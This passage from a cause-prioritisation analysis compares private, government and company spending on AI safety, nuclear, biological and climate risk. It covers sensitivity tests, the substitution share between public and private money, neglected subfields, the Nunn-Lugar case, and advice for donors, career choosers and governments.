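AI safety is also the only one of the four areas whose level 2 total includes company spending. The biological total has no figure for what drug companies spend of their own money on preparing for pandemics, and the climate total leaves out company research. This difference makes AI safety look less neglected than it would in a strict comparison.

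At level 3, the AI and nuclear ranges overlap almost completely. Both rest on assumed percentages, so an analyst can put either one first by choosing a different percentage. The figure for biological risk is better supported because it comes from an official American count. That count's total of about $14 billion is above the top of the AI range, and including other countries' spending would raise it further.

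A full ranking at level 4 isn't possible because biological risk could come anywhere from first to last, depending on how much ordinary health care is included.

### Changing one choice at a time

The baseline in the next table uses 2025 figures for AI, excludes weapons budgets, which are recorded separately, and includes company safety teams at the middle estimate.

| Choice changed | Effect on the totals | Order at level 1 | Order at level 2 |
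|---|---|---|---|
| None | AI is $0.56 billion at level 1 and $1.8 billion at level 2 | Nuclear, biological, AI, climate | AI, then nuclear and biological about equal, then climate |
| 2026 instead of 2025 | AI rises to as much as $1.7 billion at level 1 and $2.9 billion at level 2 | Same | AI and nuclear about equal on mostly American figures; AI still first on worldwide ones |
| Weapons budgets in | Nuclear rises to $121–123 billion at level 2 | Same | AI, biological, climate, nuclear |
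| Company safety work out | AI falls to $0.7 billion at level 2 | Same | AI first by a wider margin |
| Incremental instead of full climate cost | Climate falls from $1.9–2.5 trillion to $0.8–1.2 trillion at the wider levels | Same | Same |

Using 2026 as the comparison year could triple the figure for AI safety philanthropy without changing the order at level 1. The gap with nuclear risk would widen, with AI receiving about 53 times as much private money if nuclear giving stays the same. At level 2, AI could lose its lead. If funders make only the grants that are traceable so far, AI's level 2 total would hardly change.

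Adding weapons budgets changes the level 2 ranking the most, moving nuclear risk from near the top to the bottom, unless climate change includes the full $185 billion from adding up every climate grant, in which case climate change stays last. An analyst who adds weapons because some people believe they prevent war would also have to add AI development if people made a similar case for it. With the assumed $50–100 billion for development, AI's total would rise to $51–105 billion. Biological risk would then be the most neglected of the four, though the amount of work on preventing catastrophes would not have changed.

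AI safety is most clearly the least funded of the four when company safety work is left out. The highest remaining total for 2025 is about $0.85 billion, less than a third of the lowest nuclear figure. For 2026 it is just under $2 billion, which still leaves AI safety the least funded.

Counting the full price of electric cars and solar farms, instead of only a share of it, makes climate change look two or three times less neglected but doesn't change its rank at any of levels 1 to 3. Even the lower climate estimate would have to fall by 98% to reach the top of the nuclear range at level 3. Fuel savings could lower the estimate a great deal, but probably not by that much unless they cancelled out nearly all of buyers' extra costs.

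AI safety is more neglected than climate change at every level in every test. The smallest gap is sevenfold, in philanthropy for 2026. When only philanthropy is counted, nuclear risk is also more neglected than AI safety in every test. The comparison with nuclear risk is much less certain when all dedicated money is counted. AI safety is then more neglected on the middle estimates for 2025, but not if company teams cost nearly twice as much as assumed, and possibly not in 2026 on the American figures.

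Biological risk and AI change places between levels 1 and 2. Donors give less to biological risk than to AI, but total dedicated spending is probably lower for AI. People who disagree about which of the two is more neglected may be using different levels.

### How much importance or tractability would outweigh the gaps

80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) describes its list as a ranking of where additional work and resources would do the most good. Spending is only one factor in that ranking. If returns are logarithmic, a problem with 18 times the spending of another gives the same value per extra dollar when its importance times its tractability is also 18 times as high, for example if it is six times as important and three times as tractable.

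The last column of the table shows how much smaller the required advantage is if returns diminish as slowly as Open Philanthropy assumed for GiveWell in 2021 (η = 0.375).

| Difference in spending | Advantage needed, logarithmic returns | Points on 80,000 Hours' scale | Advantage needed, η = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All climate finance against AI philanthropy, the mismatched comparison | 3,600 times | 7.1 | 22 times |
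| Climate against AI philanthropy | 21–33 times | 2.6–3.0 | 3–4 times |
| AI against nuclear philanthropy, 2025 | 18 times | 2.5 | 3 times |
| AI philanthropy in 2026, if plans succeed, against 2025 | 3 times | 1.0 | 1.5 times |
| Nuclear risk with weapons budgets against without | 31–47 times | 3.0–3.3 | About 4 times |
| AI at level 2 with company teams against without | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 1.4 times |
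| Climate at full cost against incremental cost | About 2 times | 0.7 | 1.3 times |

If returns are logarithmic, the mismatched comparison implies that climate change would have to be 3,600 times as important or tractable as AI safety before a donor should prefer it, which few people would believe of any problem. In the corrected comparison, the factor is 21–33, which people with different views about the two risks could reasonably believe.

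The last three rows of the table show changes in what an analyst counts. By the consistency rule, none of these changes should affect the value of a donation. The factor in each row is the size of the error if the analyst keeps tractability fixed.

Growth in spending from one year to the next is different, because more money really has used up more opportunities. Suppose Wiblin was right that each doubling of effort would remove about 1% of the risk from AI. Going from $10 million in 2017 to $1.8 billion in 2025 is about seven and a half doublings, which would have removed about 7% of the risk. The danger would be nearly as large as before, but an extra dollar would achieve only about 1/180 as much. AI's score has fallen from 8 points to about 3.5.

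This calculation leaves out everything else that has changed since 2017. AI has advanced enormously, which may have made the risk larger, and researchers now have real systems to study, which may have made the risk more tractable. Either change could offset part of the 180-fold fall.

Depending on what a donor wants to prevent, the difference in importance between AI and nuclear risk could easily outweigh the gap in philanthropic funding. 80,000 Hours puts the chance that nuclear war permanently ruins humanity's prospects at about 0.01% over the next century. For AI, Todd cites a survey in which researchers' median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, was over 5%, and he thinks 5% is too low. If 5% and 0.01% are taken at face value, AI is 500 times as important, which more than outweighs an 18-fold difference in funding.

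A donor who cares mainly about people alive today might reach the opposite conclusion. The nuclear profile puts an individual's chance of dying in a nuclear war at about 1%. If every extremely bad AI outcome killed everyone, the chance of dying from AI would be 5%, making AI only five times as important. The 18-fold difference in funding would then outweigh the difference in importance and favour nuclear risk by a factor of three to four.

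Both calculations assume that doubling private grants would solve the same share of each problem. This may overstate what nuclear grants would achieve, because doubling them adds about $32 million to a field where governments already spend billions and control the weapons. If doubling nuclear grants would solve only a quarter as large a share of the problem as doubling AI grants would, nuclear risk loses its advantage.

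Much smaller differences could decide whether nuclear or biological risk ranks higher. Biological risk received at least twice as much private giving as nuclear risk in 2025, and their level 2 totals are too close to separate. Todd considers a pandemic that kills over 100 million people about as likely this century as a large nuclear war, thinks an engineered one could be far worse, and calls pandemics an unusually solvable problem. If biological risk is even three times as severe or three times as solvable as nuclear risk, that matters more than the difference in funding.

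## Which count should guide a donor

Nuclear risk is the most neglected of the four if we count only private giving, but AI safety probably is if we count all dedicated money. The wider count is the right guide for a donor if government money uses up the opportunities that a donation would otherwise pay for, but the private count is the better guide if governments mostly pay for something else.

### The argument over MacArthur's exit

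Funders and researchers have argued about this since the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding nuclear work. In *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*, Todd worries that people with decades of experience will no longer find jobs in the field. He suggests that a group of smaller donors could step in with $3 million or more a year.

Sceptics answer that donors can infer little from MacArthur's exit about the value of an extra dollar, because losing all $47 million a year of nuclear philanthropy would cut total spending of about $4 billion by only 1.2%. The reply is that most of the $4 billion pays for different work. Counting it would be like adding AI companies' development budgets to AI safety grants and concluding that AI safety is well funded.

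That comparison goes too far, because AI development may well raise the risk from AI, whereas guarding uranium and stopping more countries from getting the bomb almost certainly lower nuclear risk. A fairer comparison is with the money AI companies spend on making chatbots reliable, some of which helps with safety.

Both sides could agree on every budget figure and still disagree about how much of the government money does what a donation would do. We can write this as

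relevant resources = P + s × G

where P is philanthropy, G is government spending and s is the share of G that does what donations would do. The table sets G at $4 billion and lets P fall from $47 million to $30 million. The last column assumes logarithmic returns.

| s | Relevant resources before | After | Fall | Rise in the value of an extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $47 million | $30 million | 36% | 57% |
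| 0.01 | $87 million | $70 million | 20% | 24% |
| 0.1 | $447 million | $430 million | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | $4,047 million | $4,030 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The sceptics' case holds even if only a tenth of government money substitutes for donations, because MacArthur's exit would still hardly matter. The exit transformed the value of nuclear grants only if s is around 1% or lower. That is a strong claim about nuclear risk as a whole, though it may be true of particular kinds of work.

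The $4 billion is the average of a distribution fitted to 80,000 Hours' older range of $1–10 billion. That range already included a discount for quality, so multiplying the average by s would discount some of the same money twice. But $4 billion also lies within the undiscounted range, from $2.6 billion for mostly American programmes to about $6 billion worldwide, so it can stand in for G here.

A donor who sets s to 0 must also count only the part of the problem that donor-funded work could solve. Suppose such work could never remove more than a tenth of nuclear risk. The donor should then compare $30 million with a tenth of the problem, which gives the same ratio as comparing $300 million with all of it. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a forum post on mistakes in rough estimates of this kind, recommends defining a problem by whatever work one counts as spending on it. People who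 quote the $30 million usually still count the full importance of nuclear war.

### What could tell us the value of s

Nobody has measured s for any of the four risks. The best evidence would come from watching what happens when one kind of funder leaves, or from asking who would have paid for a project if its donor had said no.

For nuclear risk, MacArthur's exit is a natural experiment. If governments were close substitutes for philanthropists, they would have hired the analysts MacArthur used to support or paid for their work. Todd expected that they would not, but checking this would require tracing the former grantees. The exit also hurt some groups less than others. The Nuclear Threat Initiative ran a deficit in 2022 but still had $79 million in net assets. Todd points out that only philanthropists can fund some work, such as lobbying. So s is probably near 0 for criticism of a government's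 nuclear policy and much higher for securing dangerous materials.

AI safety has clear examples at both extremes. A public dollar in the Alignment Project, the British research fund that companies and charities also pay into, does exactly what a private one does, so s is 1. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) notes that METR, which tests advanced AI models, cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation. Money tied to the companies therefore cannot substitute for other funding of this kind of independent testing.

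For climate change, commercial money matters more than government money, and sales figures would help estimate s. If households keep buying solar panels after a subsidy ends, a charity that buys panels for similar households is mostly paying for panels they would have bought anyway. Commercial money does almost nothing to cut methane from rice fields, so s is close to 0 for a grant with that aim.

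For biological risk, one could compare which projects public agencies and foundations accept and reject. Both fund vaccine research, so a vaccine project that a foundation turns down may well find public money. Work on checking orders for synthetic DNA may have fewer alternative funders. If Congress ends the American grants for hospital preparedness, donors could check whether anyone replaces them.

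These examples suggest that s belongs to a grant rather than to a risk. Still, an average value is enough for a rough comparison between risks. Let nuclear risk have $30 million of philanthropy and $4 billion of government money, and let AI safety have $560 million of philanthropy and about $1.24 billion from governments and companies. With the same s for both, relevant resources are equal when

30 + 4,000s = 560 + 1,240s

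which gives s = 0.19. Below that, nuclear risk is more neglected, and above it AI safety is. Using the lowest and highest nuclear totals instead of $4 billion moves the crossover to anywhere from 0.11 to 0.39. Biological risk changes places with AI safety at a lower value, about 0.07–0.14. All of these depend on the guess about company safety teams, but they replace a vague argument about which count is "right" with a number that people can dispute.

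### Neglected solutions to well-funded problems

Some good solutions to a well-funded problem may not be well funded themselves. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, another forum post, argues that people should ask how much money goes to a particular solution. It points out that 80,000 Hours' standard example of a crowded area, mass vaccination of children, is a solution and not a problem. If charities had spent the same money on worse treatments, global health would look equally crowded, but vaccination would be an excellent thing to fund.

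One of the post's examples is food for a nuclear winter. The research group ALLFED studies foods that don't depend on sunlight. Such work gets a small fraction of the money spent on preventing nuclear war, although it could save a great many people if prevention failed.

The post's climate example is weaker. It describes protecting rainforests as the work of only a few organisations, but a commenter replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions. People easily overlook funders they don't know, and missing a few distorts the count more when the field is narrow.

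The evidence of neglect is better for another area of climate work, nuclear energy. Founders Pledge's *Three simple reasons why we think pro-nuclear climate philanthropy should (at least) triple* puts support for nuclear energy at about 2.5% of philanthropy for clean electricity. Founders Pledge attributes this to environmentalists' traditional discomfort with nuclear power and to foundations' fears for their reputations. It also reports meeting promising projects that would easily find several funders if they worked on something else. Founders Pledge raises money for this sort of work, so it isn't a neutral judge, but this is the right kind of evidence because it bears on why the money is missing as well as how much is missing.

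Sometimes there is a good reason why nobody else funds something. A biotechnology worker who commented on the forum post gave the example of a company that makes sensors from aptamers, molecules that bind to a chosen target. The company has almost no competition in aptamer sensors, but a great deal in laboratory tests as a whole. A donor who finds that nobody else funds a certain kind of air filter should check whether other filters already do the job.

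### Making any problem look neglected

One objection is that any problem looks neglected if it is defined narrowly enough. Helping one particular poor person who gets no aid is a completely neglected cause, yet it does no more good than helping the person next door.

This objection works against neglectedness alone. When importance shrinks along with spending, most of the advantage disappears. Suppose a subfield holds a share i of the wider field's importance and receives a share m of its money. Relative to the wider field, its importance per dollar is

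i / m

If a subfield has 5% of the importance and 5% of the money, the ratio is 1 and narrowing the problem to that subfield gains nothing. If every subfield gets some money, the average of their ratios, weighted by the money each receives, is also 1. So when a field's money isn't divided in proportion to importance, some parts look better than the whole and others look worse. Comparing a carefully chosen part of AI safety with the whole of climate change is therefore unfair, and so is the reverse.

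An analyst can also cheat by defining the problem more widely. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* describes a project to vaccinate 100 people. The analyst adds to the problem 100,000 unvaccinated people in a war zone whom nobody can reach, which makes it 1,000 times as important. Spending on the problem hardly changes, because nobody was helping them. If the analyst then relies on the rule of thumb that tractability rarely varies by more than a factor of 100, the project looks at least ten times better, although the money would still go to the original 100 people.

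The natural way to avoid both tricks is to divide all four risks equally finely. The next table does this for private money, using one subfield of each risk. The AI safety subfield is corrigibility, the study of how to build AI systems that accept correction. The last column assumes each subfield accounts for 5% of the wider field's importance, which is an invented figure.

| Risk | Subfield | Share of the wider field's private money | i / m if i is 5% |
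|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Support for nuclear energy | 2.5% of giving for clean electricity | 2 |
| Nuclear risk | Unofficial talks involving the United States | 3–13% | 0.4–1.6 |
| Biological risk | Vaccines against epidemic diseases | About 48% | 0.1 |
| AI safety | Corrigibility research | 0.01–0.03% | About 150–400 |

The AI figure is absurd because the table treats one fund's awards as all the private money for corrigibility research. The fund, listed on Manifund, has awarded $207,000 in 2026, including $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Other funders surely pay for similar research under other names, and so do AI companies. The vaccine figure comes from a large and well-publicised pledge, so it leaves out a smaller share of the spending.

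Equal division therefore prevents the worst unfairness, but it requires spending data that hardly anyone has and a guess at each subfield's importance that would be hard to defend. It also treats money outside a subfield as useless to it, which again amounts to setting s to 0. If a subfield receives $1 million, the rest of its field receives $1 billion, and 5% of that $1 billion helps with the same work, the subfield's relevant resources are $51 million.

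When the candidates are this narrow, it's usually better to estimate what each grant would achieve than to compare neglectedness. Spending figures are most useful for deciding which fields to search first. One commenter on the neglected-solutions post, who had written about the subject for 80,000 Hours, thought solutions vary less in effectiveness than problems do, but still wanted 1–5% of people concerned with existential risk to work on the most promising neglected solutions to climate change. That seems sensible, since a crowded field can still contain an excellent project.

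### Donations that redirect public money

A large government budget is a reason not to give if the donor would duplicate that spending, but a reason to give if the donor hopes to change how the government spends the money. The formula P + s × G leaves out the second case, because a larger G can only make a donation look worse.

The usual example is the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, which created the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) examined how much credit philanthropy deserves for it. Weeks before the act passed, the sponsors of a similar proposal had withdrawn it because of opposition in Congress. Then Ashton Carter, a Harvard researcher, briefed senators on a report about the Soviet arsenal that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had helped to fund, and several senators changed their minds. The act passed the Senate by 86 votes to 8 and committed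 $400 million, according to *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy*, which also describes nine years of groundwork. From 1982, Carnegie had brought together American and Soviet experts and politicians, including the two senators who gave the act its name.

The failed proposal is a useful comparison, but the report was not the only thing that changed in those weeks. Sam Nunn, a Democrat, had found a Republican partner in Richard Lugar, and Soviet officials had come to Washington to ask for help. Nunn was already worried about the weapons before he saw the research. Soskis concludes that a similar law might have passed without philanthropy, but almost certainly not as fast. The Soviet Union was about to break up, so a delay might have left nuclear material unguarded.

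We can estimate what such grants need to achieve. If d is the cost of the grants, M is the public money at stake, p is the increase in the chance of getting it, and e is the value of a public dollar compared with a dollar of the donor's next-best grant, the donor comes out ahead when

p × M × e > d

Suppose nine years of grants cost $50 million (an invented figure). With M at $400 million and e at 1, the grants had to raise the chance of the act passing by more than 12.5 percentage points to beat the donor's alternative. If a public dollar was worth only a quarter as much as a dollar spent on that alternative, the threshold rises to 50 points. The real threshold was probably lower, because the programme still exists and $400 million therefore understates what the act eventually brought in.

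But people remember the Nunn-Lugar Act because it worked. MacArthur's $100.8 million of grants on nuclear materials had similar goals, but its evaluators saw no clear path to the main ones. Any estimate of p should include failures like this.

A donor who wants to influence a budget should count what others spend on pushing that budget in the same direction. By this count, political work on AI looks less crowded than AI research. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that this political work is highly neglected because few large funders will support it. The donor should record AI companies' lobbying against regulation separately. That lobbying makes success harder, which should lower the estimate of tractability, but it doesn't use up the opportunities of people lobbying for regulation.

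### Money that has yet to arrive

The effect of a grant made today depends partly on what others will give later, which matters most for AI safety because its funding is growing so quickly. If other funders would pay for the same research a year later, the grant only makes it happen a year sooner. That could still be valuable if powerful AI is close.

Forecasts are a poor substitute for records, even when they come from funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million, about two to five times as much, according to Manifund. The fund expected its Freedom Track, one part of the round, to account for $2–4 million, but it reached $31 million, about eight to sixteen times as much. Forecasts for narrow areas are likely to be particularly bad.

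Some future spending happens only after a disaster. If the chance of a nuclear war in a given year is 0.1%, and the world would spend $1 trillion on feeding the survivors, expected spending on the response is $1 billion that year. Counting that $1 billion makes research on emergency food look much less neglected, but a government cannot buy several years of research in the first month of a famine. Only emergency money that could replace work done beforehand should count, and that may be a very small share.

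### Guidance for donors, workers and governments

A donor choosing grants should count private money plus any public or company money that would pay for the same work. For a particular grant, the donor can ask which other funders the applicant has approached, what they said, and what would happen without the money. When choosing between whole fields, a donor who thinks less than a tenth of public and company money substitutes for donations should treat nuclear risk as more neglected than AI safety. If the share is more than about 40%, AI safety is more neglected. Between those shares, spending figures don't show which field is more neglected, so the donor should decide by importance and tractability.

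Individual donors can also look for work that large foundations avoid. Donors cannot deduct gifts to American groups that lobby without limit, so many prefer research charities. If a deduction saves a donor 35%, a $1 million gift to research costs $650,000. Giving $650,000 to a lobbying group is better only if each dollar does more than about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar given to research. That threshold is low if political work is as neglected as its supporters believe.

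*A person choosing a career* should pay more attention to the number of people in a field than to its funding. A comment under *Against neglectedness* suggests combining the two:

effective resources = √(funding × people)

More funding makes each additional worker more productive, but it also makes each unit of effective resources less valuable. If returns are logarithmic, the two effects cancel exactly, so the value of another worker depends only on how many workers there already are. If returns diminish as slowly as Open Philanthropy assumed for GiveWell, tripling the funding makes another worker about 40% more valuable. A funding boom therefore shouldn't deter people from joining a field, and may be a reason to join.

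Governments and companies also pay salaries, so private giving is a poor guide to how many jobs exist. Narrow solutions are also a poor guide for choosing a career. The 80,000 Hours writer who commented on neglected solutions thought a problem is broad enough to aim at for 5, 10 or even 20 years, but the best solutions change too quickly for that. A neglected project that suits a donor this year may no longer exist by the time a student finishes a doctorate.

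Personal fit can matter more than any of these spending gaps. In 80,000 Hours' framework, it can make up to a hundredfold difference between problems, compared with the 18-fold gap between AI and nuclear philanthropy. Few people will face a hundredfold difference, but someone with ten years' experience in arms control should need a very good reason to retrain as a programmer.

*A government setting a budget* should use the widest count for which it has reasonable data, normally level 3, and include other countries' spending where that spending also protects its own citizens. Before increasing a nuclear budget because private donors have left, it should check whether public programmes already do the work. It should also separate programmes by what they do, because a country may spend plenty on guarding nuclear materials and almost nothing on talks with its rivals.

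Governments also spend sums too large for the usual rule that an extra dollar's value is inversely proportional to existing spending. Under logarithmic returns, adding D to existing spending of R is worth k × ln(1 + D/R), where k is a constant. For $1 million added to a $100 million field, this is nearly the same as the simple estimate, k × D/R. For $1 billion, the simple estimate gives 10k, while the logarithmic formula gives about 2.4k. A finance ministry that used a donor's neglectedness score would therefore overstate the benefit of the $1 billion about fourfold, even if the field could hire enough people to spend the money well.
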